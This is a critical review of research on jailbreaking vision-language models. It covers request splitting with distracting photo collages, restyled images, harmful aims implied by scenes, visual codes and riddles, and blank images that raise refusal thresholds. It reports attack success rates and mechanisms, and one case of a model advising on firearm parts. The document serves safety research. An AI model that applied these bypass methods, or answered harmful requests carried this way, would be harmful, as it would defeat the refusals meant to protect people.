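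| Picture sent to GPT-4o | Harmful answers | Change from the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request as an image | 3.20% | |
| Request in parts | 18.80% | +15.60 |
| Parts and nine noise images | 20.00% | +1.20 |
| Parts and one photograph, shown nine times | 24.66% | +4.66 |
| Parts and nine similar photographs | 32.53% | +7.87 |
| Parts and nine contrasting photographs | 43.73% | +11.20 |

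The rate rose by 40.5 points from the first row to the last. Splitting the request added 15.6 points, and including contrasting photographs added the other 24.9, about three-fifths of the rise. These shares might have been different if the researchers had added the photographs first, but they did not report a test of photographs with an unsplit request.

The 15.6-point difference is not evidence about distracting pictures, because both conditions showed the model only images of text. Splitting the request more finely raised the rate to as much as 29.86 percent, also without any photographs. Splitting works against text-only models too, since each part may look harmless alone. Yang and colleagues count it as a form of distraction because, they argue, it spreads the model's focus over several tasks, but a model could answer several harmless-looking questions without being distracted.

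The noise images are the most useful control. Adding nine panels makes the collage larger, changes its shape and probably increases the number of image tokens, and any of these changes might affect refusal. Noise panels make the same changes, but they raised the number of harmful answers only from 141 to 150 out of 750, which could be chance. The photographs' effect must therefore have come from what they showed.

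This result also narrows what "complexity" can mean in the hypothesis. Random noise is about as complex as an image can be pixel by pixel, but Yang and colleagues argue that it carries little information and that models recognise it easily. If they are right, "complexity" has to mean recognisable content, and neither fine visual detail nor a large amount of input is enough.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that pictures distract more when they differ more from one another. However, they chose the contrasting photographs to differ as much as possible from the request as well as from each other, while the similar ones apparently matched the request closely. For a request about weapons, the closest matches might be photographs of weapons, which could remind the model of the harmful subject and make it more likely to refuse. Part of the 11.2-point difference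 may therefore come from removing that reminder. Randomly chosen photographs would have helped to separate the two effects, but the paper does not report a test with them. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the complexity of the pictures matters and their content does not, since the researchers selected the photographs by content.

The effect varied with the subject of the request. Adding contrasting photographs raised the rate from 28.66 to 73.33 percent for finance, but only from 4.66 to 18.00 percent for self-harm. If the pictures impose a similar load whatever the subject, the difference must also depend on how firmly GPT-4o refuses each subject without them.

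### Distraction distance

To put a number on distraction, Yang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that turns text and pictures into vectors of the same kind, so that a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. They computed one vector for the harmful request and one for each added picture, then summed the distances between them:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are two of these vectors and ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Each pair counts twice. This "distraction distance" was 399 for one photograph shown nine times, 1,379 for nine similar photographs and 1,879 for nine contrasting ones, the same order as their success rates.

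The researchers acknowledge that the measure follows the success rate only when they vary either the number of pictures or the way of choosing them, but not both. They suggest this may be because CLIP represents pictures differently from the target model. A simpler reason may be that D is a total, so it grows with the number of pictures as well as with the differences between them. For a request and nine pictures, D adds up 90 distances, which average about 21 in the contrasting set. For a request and three contrasting pictures, it adds up only 12, so at the same average the total would be roughly 250. A single photograph shown nine times has a higher total, 399, but its success rate was lower, at 24.7 percent against 31.6 percent for the three contrasting pictures.

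The paper gives no distraction distance for the noise images, so it is unclear whether the measure would have ranked them correctly. The measure is also based on a different model's representation of the input, so it doesn't show what happens inside GPT-4o. Calling the result "distraction" assumes that differences in this representation disturb the target model.

The theory behind the measure has a more basic problem. The supplement to *Distraction is All You Need* calls the collages "semantically out-of-distribution", but it defines this by the model's output. An input x is semantically out-of-distribution whenever the model's answer f(x) belongs to C, the set of undesired answers, which includes harmful content, off-topic replies and unjustified refusals.

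This definition makes the explanation circular. Even a plain typed request would count as out-of-distribution if the model complied with it, however many similar requests its safety training contained. The researchers say they cannot measure how far out-of-distribution an input is for a closed model, so they estimate this with distraction distance, and they describe the theory as still in development. The GPT-4o comparisons remain informative because they do not depend on the definition.

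### The accompanying instructions

Part of the collage's success came from the typed message. Yang and colleagues kept the nine contrasting photographs and varied only the wording. A message that only stated the task got harmful answers to 32.00 percent of requests. Adding a sentence that gave the exchange a setting raised this to 39.73 percent, and adding a hint that the other pictures might be useful raised it to 43.73 percent.

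The researchers attribute both increases to the model's attention being spread more thinly. This is reasonable for the hint, which directs the model towards irrelevant panels, but the hint added only 4 points. The setting added almost 8 points and may have worked just by making the request seem legitimate. Such changes in wording can have large effects. In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues presented the same harmful aims in six frames, such as a story or an academic analysis, and the average success rates of the most and least effective frames differed by more than 40 points.

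### Whole requests and divided ones

There is some evidence that unrelated pictures do little to help an attacker who leaves the request whole, which counts against the idea that extra load weakens refusals in general. When Wang and colleagues attached one unrelated nature photograph to a harmful request, the success rate rose only from 34.77 to 35.49 percent. Pictures related to the task, such as an authorization document, raised it by 8 to 13 points. If the pictures worked simply by distracting the model, the irrelevant ones should have raised it more. However, one photograph is a much weaker distraction than nine, so the result does not rule out that a crowded collage weakens refusals.

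Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, repeated the collage attack on six mostly newer models, using the same 750 requests and the same judge model. They got harmful answers to between 34 and 56 percent of the requests. Unrelated written questions, shown as images, worked at least as well as photographs on all six models, so the distracting material does not have to be visually rich. When they left the harmful request whole, the open models they tested kept refusing it despite the unrelated questions around it.

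These results fit a narrower version of the hypothesis. A model has to read each part of a divided request to answer it, but has to notice what the parts mean together to refuse it. Unrelated material may interfere more with noticing the combined meaning than with reading the parts. Unlike general overload, this would explain how the extra material can keep a model from refusing but leave it able to find the right panels and write a harmful answer.

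The distracting pictures might instead work without overloading the model. A page that mixes ordinary photographs with short questions looks like a quiz or a school exercise, and the model may treat it as one. Noise panels would not make the page look like an exercise, and photographs related to the harmful subject would do so less strongly. The GPT-4o results fit either explanation.

### Where the model's attention goes

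Researchers with access to a language model's parameters can measure its attention directly. A token's attention weights add up to one, so adding tokens tends to leave less weight for the rest. This dilution cannot fully explain the collage's effect, because noise panels should cause it too. For distraction to work through attention, the photographs' content would have to draw weight away from the harmful parts.

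Yang and colleagues had no access to attention in GPT-4o. Their only evidence about attention is a comparison in the supplement, where they examined an open model, LLaVA-OneVision-Chat-7B, as it produced the first token of its answer. Attention was concentrated on the harmful content in an earlier attack that uses a harmful picture, but was spread out with the collage. The supplement gives no numbers, and attention would probably spread out over any picture with a dozen panels, including one that the model refused.

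The success rates on this model also weaken the argument. The collage succeeded on 55.87 percent of requests and the earlier attack on 48.80 percent, a much smaller gap than on GPT-4o. If the attention map is typical, the model often gave harmful answers even when its attention was on the harmful content.

Tests on harmless questions provide better evidence that unrelated pictures can interfere with a model. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added up to five unhelpful pictures to 9,052 multiple-choice questions, each about a single picture. Across three open models, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra picture and by 13.3 points with five. With plain black images of the same size, it fell by only 0.9 and 3.2 points. As with the noise panels in the collage, most of the effect came from what the pictures showed.

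The models' accuracy fell mainly because the extra pictures were present, not because the models chose the wrong one. With five extra pictures, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, fell by 13.1 points, and telling it which picture to use recovered only 2.3 of them. Accuracy returned to normal when the researchers removed the other pictures after the model had chosen the right one. In the collage, the typed message also tells the model which panels to use, but the remaining panels can still affect the answer.

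Huynh and colleagues then measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL. About 10 to 15 percent of the attention from the question's words went to pictures, and this total changed little as the number of pictures grew. The relevant picture received 57 to 66 percent of that attention when there was one extra picture, depending on the test, and 23 to 39 percent when there were five. The latter is still more than an equal share among six pictures, but the irrelevant pictures together received most of the attention that went to pictures.

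To test whether this mattered, the researchers blocked connections in the model's middle layers. They looked at questions that the model answered correctly with one picture but got wrong when five irrelevant ones were added. Blocking the connections from the irrelevant pictures to the text corrected 47 percent of these errors, and it made wrong only 5 percent of the answers that had been right both with and without the extra pictures. Blocking the connections between pictures corrected 10 percent of the errors and made 57 percent of the right answers wrong. Irrelevant pictures therefore seem to do much of their damage by changing how the model represents the question.

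In the three models that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied, safety-relevant information from a picture also passed through the text after it in the middle layers. Irrelevant pictures could plausibly disturb a safety judgement at the same stage. Huynh and colleagues did not test harmful requests, but other researchers could use their method to block the text's access to the unrelated photographs while an open model processes a collage. The Distraction Hypothesis would gain strong support if the model then refused harmful collages and still answered harmless ones. If it kept complying with the harmful ones, either the photographs would have to work in some other way, or splitting the request would be the main reason the attack succeeds.

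The attention a picture receives does not reliably measure its influence. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added irrelevant figures to the diagrams in mathematics problems and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. While writing, the model gave the whole image 2.04 percent of its attention with one added figure and 1.76 percent with four. Accuracy fell when figures were added, and most of the drop came with the first. The researchers warn that their measure misses information that has already passed from the image into other tokens. This matters because, in the blocking experiment, cutting only the direct connection from irrelevant pictures to the final token corrected just 3 percent of errors.

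The results of Bae and colleagues also count against taking "processing load" literally. Adding more figures did not lengthen the model's reasoning, and only about a quarter of the reasoning texts mentioned the added figures. But increasing the number of irrelevant sentences in the question from one to four lengthened the average reasoning from 2,558 to 3,181 words. Pictures seem to change what information the model uses without giving it visibly more work.

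Their other tests only partly support the idea that the least related pictures distract most. When models had to identify the main object in a photograph, objects associated with a different answer, such as a bird cage beside a vehicle, did the most damage. Objects associated with the right answer did little or none. On the mathematics problems, unrelated tables did more damage than additional geometric figures.

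### Attention to the harmful content

In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to dangerous content in a picture. They showed the model pictures of dangerous and harmless objects and asked how to make the item shown. Attention from the words of the question to the object was low in both cases, even though there were no unrelated pictures. Adding a safety instruction did not help. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture increased attention to the object and moved the model's hidden states for dangerous and harmless objects further apart.

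A description also puts the danger into words, and these models are better at refusing danger stated in text, so attention may not explain the whole improvement. The picture still contributed. When the researchers removed it and kept the description, the hidden states for dangerous and harmless objects were less distinct.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using the newer Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In openly harmful written requests, which the models refused, harmful words received 16.23 percent of the attention given to text. When the danger was in the picture and the models failed to refuse, the risky image tokens received only 2.98 percent of the attention given to the image.

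The two percentages are not directly comparable. A picture often has far more tokens than a question, so a small region of it could receive a small share of attention and still influence the answer. The comparison is also between text that the models refused and pictures that they answered. Comparing refused pictures with answered ones would better show whether attention affects refusal.

These two studies make it plausible that weak attention to visual danger contributes to unsafe answers. They suggest that this attention is already weak without unrelated pictures, which leaves less of it for such pictures to reduce. Neither study added unrelated pictures to the input, so they do not show that such pictures reduce attention to the danger.

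In Wang and colleagues' tests, authorization documents raised the success rate most. At one late layer, Gemma 3 paid less attention to both the harmful words and the picture when the picture was an authorization document than when it showed danger. The document apparently did not draw attention away from the harmful words to itself.

A model may attend to a dangerous object and still not refuse. Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 37 percent overlooked the danger in the picture. The other 63 percent responded to the risky content but missed what it meant for safety. In one of these, the model identified the object as a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. More attention to the object would probably not have changed that answer, because the model had already identified it.

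## Style transfer: the look of a picture against what it depicts

Style transfer, the technical name for restyling, is meant to change how a picture looks without changing what it shows. It can turn a photograph of a kitchen into a pencil sketch or an oil painting with the same stove in the same corner. Current tools typically use an image-generating model to produce the new version from the original picture and some indication of the wanted style. Blending adds a second object and shuffling breaks up the layout, so both change what there is to recognise. Restyling is therefore a more direct test of whether refusals depend on how a picture looks or on what it shows.

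If safety training covered mainly photographs, models should refuse a harmful scene less often as a sketch than as a photograph. The style should make little difference if refusals depend on what the picture depicts, unless the model interprets the sketch differently. Evaluations of vision-language models often treat an unfamiliar style as a typical out-of-distribution input. *MME-Survey* (2024), for example, defines robustness to such inputs as the ability to handle new kinds of content, such as styles missing from the training data, and mentions a test set of simple sketches. But current models may already be familiar with sketches, since web-scale datasets probably contain many of them.

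Restyling also changes some of what a picture depicts. The image generator may drop a small object, smear the lettering on a label or turn one tool into another. If a model then answers a request it would have refused with the original image, the cause could be the new style or the altered content.

### The case for style as a weakness

*Adversarial Style Optimization* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for style, arguing that models can interpret a picture's content whatever its style, but that particular styles bypass their refusals. Zhao and colleagues proposed the same pattern for shuffled inputs, which models can still interpret but fail to refuse.

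The researchers tested two open models, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, and two commercial ones, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench and a newer collection, VLBreakBench. A judge model labelled each answer as harmful or not. The researchers restyled pictures produced by earlier attacks, including the shuffling attack, rather than ordinary photographs of harmful things. Their results therefore show how much style adds to an attack that already works part of the time.

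With the full method, the attack success rate rose in 19 of 20 combinations of model, benchmark and earlier attack. The average change was a rise of 3.6 points, and the changes ranged from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 7.8 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 55.0 to 62.8 percent. Some of the smallest gains may come from a single extra harmful answer. The percentages for the commercial models on VLBreakBench are consistent with a sample of 139 requests, where one such answer adds 0.72 points, and two of the reported gains are exactly that size.

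The gains were also uneven across subjects. When the researchers restyled one earlier attack on Qwen3-VL, its success rate rose by 8.5 points for requests for legal opinions but stayed at 2.1 percent for illegal activity and 29.6 percent for malware. A model might reasonably answer some legal questions, so a rise there is weaker evidence of a safety failure than the same rise for illegal activity would be.

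The 3.6-point average gain comes from two steps. The researchers first tried 16 ready-made styles on each target and kept the one with the highest success rate. They then trained the image editor to make that style more effective against the same target. On the two open models, the best ready-made style added between 1.3 and 2.3 points to each of three earlier attacks, and the training accounted for most of the remaining gain.

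Only the first step bears on ordinary changes of style, and its effect is small enough that it could come partly from selecting the best style. As with the best of three shuffles, the highest of 16 success rates would usually be above the original rate even if no style had any real effect. A control in Luo and colleagues' supplement, which added random noise to the attack pictures at five strengths, supports this concern. On Qwen3-VL, the original pictures succeeded 38.99 percent of the time, while the best of the five noise levels and the best of the 16 styles both reached 40.48 percent.

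The researchers instead infer from the noise test that refusals withstand random disturbance but not coherent changes of style. They compare noise with the full method, which reached 42.98 percent on Qwen3-VL. The GPT-4.1-mini results support this better, because noise lowered the rate from 54.3 percent to between 48 and 51 percent, while the full method raised it to 57.4 percent. But the full method also used training and repeated attempts, which the noise test did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of style.

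The method's gain over the original attack depends on repeated attempts. The full method allows up to ten attempts on each picture and keeps any that succeeds. When Luo and colleagues allowed only one attempt, the success rates on Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 were 48.28 and 47.06 percent, identical to those of the original attack without restyling. With up to ten attempts, they were 53.27 and 52.28 percent. The study reports no test that gave the original pictures ten attempts. The gain was repeatable across five random seeds, but every run of the full method included the extra attempts.

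### Why some styles might work better

Luo and colleagues grouped their styles by how each might affect a model. Drawing and print textures might make objects harder to recognise. Geometric styles such as cubism might make it harder to identify how objects are positioned relative to each other. Moody genre styles might evoke unsafe situations. Safety training might be looser for illustrated styles, such as manga and children's books, because they are obviously unrealistic.

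Only the idea about illustrated styles is a version of the coverage explanation. The ideas about textures and geometry assume that the model misreads the picture, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim that understanding does not depend on style. If a texture works by hiding an object from the model, the safety training may be adequate for the objects the model does recognize.

The researchers compared the styles on Qwen3-VL and GPT-4.1-mini, using two earlier attacks. The texture group was the most successful on both models, and 1990s anime did noticeably worse than textures in the one case they describe. This ranking fits neither the idea that models treat illustrations more leniently nor the idea that stranger styles work better. The texture group includes black-and-white and vintage photographs, which are among the least unusual pictures on the web, and black-and-white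 was the most successful style in one of the tests on GPT-4.1-mini. Cubism departs much further from an ordinary photograph, yet its group did less well.

Luo and colleagues suggest that grain and reduced tones hide harmful content from the model's safety mechanisms, but these changes could also hide it from the rest of the model. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have needed to ask the models what the restyled pictures showed, and they report no such test. Their conference summary nevertheless presents robust understanding as an empirical finding. The harmful answers are indirect evidence for it, since a model that misread a picture entirely would rarely produce an answer that matched the harmful request. But these answers don't show whether the models understood the pictures on which the attack failed.

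### Styles fixed in advance

*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests restyled pictures without searching for effective styles. Its benchmark, SceneSafetyBench, has 75 tasks, each pairing a picture from the web with a question about the situation it shows. Each picture shows the conditions before an activity, the activity under way or its outcome, and so implies a harmful aim that the question never states. The benchmark tests whether the model infers that aim and helps with it. The researchers made four restyled versions of each picture and asked the same question about the original and all four versions.

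They gave all 375 combinations to five open models and three commercial ones (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). A judge model scored each answer for harmfulness, for how well it served the implied aim and for detail. An attack counted as successful if all three scores were at least 3, even though the harmfulness scale runs to 10 and the other two run to 5. On 50 answers from one model, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 92 percent of the time and was somewhat stricter than the raters.

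| Version of the picture | Average success | Models above their original rate | Models below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | | |
| Pixel art | 57.0% | 1 | 7 |
| Pencil sketch | 59.7% | 3 | 3 |
| Oil painting | 57.0% | 1 | 7 |
| Film noir | 61.7% | 3 | 4 |

Restyling made harmful help slightly less common on average, and only film noir matched the originals. Of the 32 combinations of model and style, 8 had a higher success rate than the original picture, 21 a lower one and 3 the same. Each rate is based on 75 answers, so one answer changes it by 1.3 points, and many of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate changed most, falling from 64.0 percent on the originals to between 50.7 and 53.3 percent on the restyled versions. Without that model, film noir would average 1.7 points above the originals, but pixel art and oil painting would still be more than 3 points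 below.

Average harmfulness stayed between 5.07 and 5.22 across all five versions. The score for serving the implied aim fell from 4.02 for the originals to between 3.80 and 3.91 for the restyled versions. If restyling had led to many more refusals, harmfulness should have fallen clearly. It seems more likely that the models missed the point of some redrawn scenes and gave less relevant help. But the averages leave out attempts that a company's own policy filter blocked, so blocking could explain part of the fall for the commercial models.

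### Whether the two studies conflict

Restyling images raised jailbreak success in one study and mostly lowered it in the other. Much of the difference arises because Luo and colleagues report results with the best style for each target, while Wu and colleagues report results with every style they made.

Wu and colleagues' figures can be used to imitate a search by picking the restyled version that did best on each of the eight models. This gives an average of 62.7 percent, against 61.5 percent for the originals. The gain of about 1.2 points from choosing among four styles is close to the 1.3 to 2.3 points that Luo and colleagues got from choosing among 16. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with an average effect near zero or slightly below it, combined with differences between models that a search can exploit. Some of those differences will be due to chance, though others may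 be real.

The studies also differed in how openly harmful their inputs were. Many of the attack pictures that Luo and colleagues restyled came with text that pointed to a harmful request, so models already tended to refuse, and a new style might weaken that tendency. In SceneSafetyBench, the question is not openly harmful, and often no single object in the picture is either. If a model already misses the danger in the original photograph, there is no refusal for restyling to weaken. This could hide a real effect of style on refusals, although the originals failed 38.5 percent of the time, which left room for improvement.

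Jeong and colleagues' older test of GPT-4V points the same way, since most of their four unusual styles rarely got harmful answers without blending. The remaining style was a larger exception than anything in SceneSafetyBench, so we can't conclude that style never matters. But the studies that chose their styles beforehand contradict the claim that changing the style is generally enough to get past refusals.

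### Does understanding survive restyling?

The coverage explanation needs models to go on understanding restyled pictures. Li, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SAVER*, found that models make more mistakes about them. They started from photographs in which people had labelled at least five objects, redrew each one as a cartoon, game scene, graffiti, painting and sketch, and removed poor versions by hand. They then asked 13 models to describe the 1,800 pictures and counted hallucinations, meaning objects that a description mentioned but the picture did not contain. Their main measure was

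hallucination rate = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned.

In detailed descriptions, this rate was higher on all five styles than on photographs for all 13 models. LLaVA-1.5 had a rate of 6.8 percent on photographs and between 9.1 and 12.0 percent on restyled pictures. GPT-4o's rate rose from 4.7 percent on photographs to 10.3 percent on cartoons, but only to 5.6 percent on sketches. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate also rose on every style, but the share of its descriptions with at least one hallucination fell from 18.3 percent on photographs to 13.3 percent on sketches and 14.3 percent on game scenes.

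Some of these errors may come from the redrawing rather than the style. The labels describe the original photograph, so if the image generator turned a cup into a bowl and the model correctly reported a bowl, the method could count that as a hallucination. Li, Kong and colleagues tried to rule this out by converting 50 restyled pictures back into photographs. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 46 to 34 percent, a difference of six descriptions. They take this as evidence that the style itself causes errors. But the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell only from 14.9 to 14.3 percent, and the second conversion could also have introduced new errors. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the extra hallucination comes from unfamiliar style and how much from altered content.

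Other evaluations give mixed results. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found insignificant differences in performance across its out-of-distribution settings. *Q-Bench-Portrait* (2026) found that most models were worse at judging the quality of computer-generated portraits than of other kinds, and suggests this is because their training pictures mostly show the real world. Judging how well a portrait is made is a different skill from recognising what it shows, so a model that judges quality badly could still identify a weapon in a drawing.

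The hallucination results cast doubt on the word "robustly" in Luo and colleagues' claim more than on the claim as a whole. A model that adds an absent chair to its description of a room has still understood most of the room. A harmful request usually depends on one or two objects or some lettering, and the model only has to get those right for the attack to work. However, a small loss of understanding is enough to explain a small change in refusals. The best ready-made styles raised success by about two points, and the hallucination rate of most models rose by more than that. *SAVER* tested older models than Luo and colleagues and used no harmful requests, so nobody has yet shown that the two effects occur on the same pictures.

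### Safety training with pictures in different styles

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the style of pictures used to make a model safer, rather than to attack it. They fine-tuned the model on generated pictures with a threatening atmosphere, such as dark laboratories with warning signs, along with neutral questions and factual answers. The training data contained no refusals and no statements that anything was dangerous. The researchers propose that the model becomes more cautious by learning the pictures' associations.

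Researchers trained 12 copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on 50 pictures in a single style, and then tested them on harmful instructions presented as pictures of text. The attack succeeded on 35.6 percent of requests before training and on between 11.2 and 13.7 percent afterwards, depending on the style. The rate was 12.8 percent after training on photorealistic pictures and 12.6 percent after training on abstract ones. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from what the pictures depict rather than how they look.

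A related comparison in the same study supports that reading. Four language models wrote the descriptions from which the pictures were generated. With 60 pictures per model, success after training ranged from 12.0 to 28.8 percent, and the highest rate came from the model whose descriptions produced the most consistently threatening scenes. Content therefore seemed to change success by up to 17 percentage points, against 2.5 for style. But the four models also wrote the training answers, which differed in length and focus, so the pictures may not account for the whole gap.

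The style result is limited evidence about jailbreaks. The test pictures showed text, so they did not resemble any of the 12 training styles. The experiment shows that caution learned from paintings carries over to pictures of text about as well as caution learned from photographs. It did not test whether a model trained to refuse harmful photographs would also refuse harmful paintings, which is the central question in the dispute about restyled attacks. It also lacked a comparison with 50 harmless pictures in the same styles, so some of the improvement might come from fine-tuning on short factual answers, whatever the pictures show. All 12 runs used the same seven-billion-parameter model.

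The researchers could extend the experiment slightly to test whether safety training depends on a picture's look or its content. They would train several copies of a model to refuse harmful pictures, using a different style for each copy, and then test every copy on every style. Each copy should refuse most reliably in its own style if safety training depends on look, while all copies should refuse about equally reliably in every style if it depends on content.

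### Meaning as the missing part of safety training

If a change of look has so little effect, the gap in safety training may lie elsewhere. A rival view holds that developers have taught models to recognise openly harmful words and objects, but not harmful meanings that emerge from a scene or from a picture and a question together. Like Luo and colleagues' account, this view blames gaps in what the training covers, but it places them in the range of situations rather than the range of styles. It predicts that an ordinary-looking photograph can get past refusals, and that making the scene clearer will help the attacker.

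Wu and colleagues have evidence for both predictions. They also built an attack that expresses a harmful request as one or more ordinary scenes with innocuous questions. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers 6.84 percent of the time when the original requests were typed, and equally often when the innocuous questions were typed without the pictures. Adding the pictures raised the rate to 87.97 percent. It rose to 94.81 percent when the researchers first had Qwen3-VL-8B check, in a separate step, whether the depicted activity was recognisable, and had unclear pictures redrawn. If the attack worked because the pictures looked strange, we would not expect more legible pictures to work better.

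The jump from 6.84 to 87.97 percent exaggerates how much the pictures weakened the model's safety. Without its picture, a question about "this scene" has no harmful subject, so a low success rate is inevitable. It is more informative to compare the typed harmful requests, which the model mostly refused, with the scenes that implied the same aims, which it mostly helped with. However, those inputs differ in wording as well as in whether they include a picture. The ablation does not test written hints of the same aims without an image, which might also have worked.

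In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) devised four ways of conveying a harmful idea in pictures without stating it openly, and compared each with a text version. They tested six models on requests from HarmBench. Three judge models labelled each answer, and only a full, usable answer to the harmful request counted as a success.

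In their best-known result, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 40.9 percent of requests written in a code of visual symbols and 10.7 percent of requests in the equivalent text code. The researchers call this a cross-modality gap, meaning that refusals learned from text do not automatically carry over to the same intent in pictures. These figures count a request as successful if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, the rates were 15.1 and 4.4 percent, which is a similar ratio.

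The other models do not show the same gap. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded in at least one attempt, both with the code and with riddles whose answer is a harmful concept.

| Model | Text code | Visual code | Text riddle | Visual riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 97.5% | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 8.2% | 24.5% | 13.2% |
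| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% | 86.2% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% | not reported | 6.3% |

Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between the visual and text codes ranged from −0.6 to 8.2 points. The text riddles succeeded more often than the visual ones on all five models with results for both. Across all four methods, the visual version had the higher success rate in 11 of 23 comparisons. A general weakness to pictures would produce a more one-sided result. The study shows that the same model can treat equivalent requests very differently in text and in pictures, and that which version succeeds more often depends on the model and the method.

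Azulay and colleagues attribute the visual riddles' lower success rate to ambiguity, since models misunderstood them more often than the written ones. A lower success rate for pictures therefore need not reflect better safety. They warn that such attacks could become more effective as models get better at interpreting images. The same concern applies to restyled scenes if the lower rates in SceneSafetyBench came from models misunderstanding them.

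The visual code spells out the harmful idea in unfamiliar symbols instead of depicting it as a photograph would, so the result is at least as good an example of an unusual format getting past refusals as it is of depicted meaning doing so. Two of the other methods test depicted meaning more directly. They use realistic scenes, or familiar objects such as book covers and signs, in which the surroundings imply something that the picture no longer shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave harmful answers to 45.6 percent of requests with the implied objects and 48.6 percent with the implied words, compared with 19.0 percent for the written version. Both Qwen models also gave harmful answers more often with the pictures than with text, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 gave them less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had mixed results, at 4.1 and 12.9 percent with the pictures compared with 8.1 percent for text.

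The picture and the text in these comparisons cannot carry exactly the same information. A realistic scene contains many details that a few sentences leave out, and it may leave unclear something that the sentences state. The text version is still a useful reference point, but a difference in results could arise because one version implied the harmful idea more clearly than the other.

Azulay and colleagues also examined Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states when a harmless object in a picture stood in for a harmful one. They measured how far these states pointed along the model's refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ. In late layers, this signal was much weaker than for the openly harmful pictures. But when they translated the hidden states into words, terms for the dangerous object remained prominent in the layers that carry meaning. The model had apparently inferred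 the danger from the scene without triggering a refusal. They suggest that the safety check may happen before the model has finished working out what the scene implies, and they call this analysis preliminary.

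## Any attached image can move the refusal threshold

Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses, although the explanations so far depend on features of the picture such as an unfamiliar form, distracting content or a harmful meaning. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) used 1,110 harmful requests that each come with a harmless picture and make sense without it. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.91 percent of the requests as plain text, 61.53 percent with the original pictures and 56.87 percent with blank images instead. The 13-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers more often with blank images (38.51 percent) than with the original pictures (31.80 percent).

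Liu, Shang and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train the image encoder and the language model separately, so an image moves the hidden states out of the region in which the language model learned to refuse. In their plots of the last input token's hidden state, inputs with an image lay apart from text-only inputs, whether the image was original, blank or noisy. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that, among several open models, those with a larger gap between their image and text embeddings were more likely to answer harmful requests unsafely.

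The broadest form of the coverage explanation treats every image as an input that safety training missed, so it predicts that adding an image will weaken refusal. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether images made the models worse at recognizing harm or shifted their refusal threshold.

### Separating discrimination from the threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, measures each possibility with a separate number. Suppose the model gives every request a risk score and refuses when the score passes a fixed level. The scores of harmless requests follow a normal curve, and those of harmful requests follow a curve of the same width whose centre is higher by a distance d′. The refusal threshold c is the fixed level, measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

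Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Under these assumptions, z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c, which gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

A higher sensitivity (d′) means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that the model refuses more often, averaged over both kinds of request.

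Given only text, one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 61.8 percent of harmful requests and 20.9 percent of harmless ones. The z values are 0.30 and −0.81, so d′ is 1.11 and c is about 0.25. With a blank image attached, it refused 29.3 and 4.8 percent. The z values are then −0.54 and −1.66, so d′ is 1.12 and c is 1.10. The model therefore distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before, but it needed a much stronger signal of risk to refuse.

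The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request, can also move the refusal threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied the same measures to 13 models under different system prompts. The average c was 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and c rose in all 13 models. The effects on d′ were smaller and less consistent.

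### A blank image in 22 settings

The LLaVA figures come from *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 open models from nine families. Five of the models have an optional reasoning mode, and testing them with it on and off brought the total to 22 settings.

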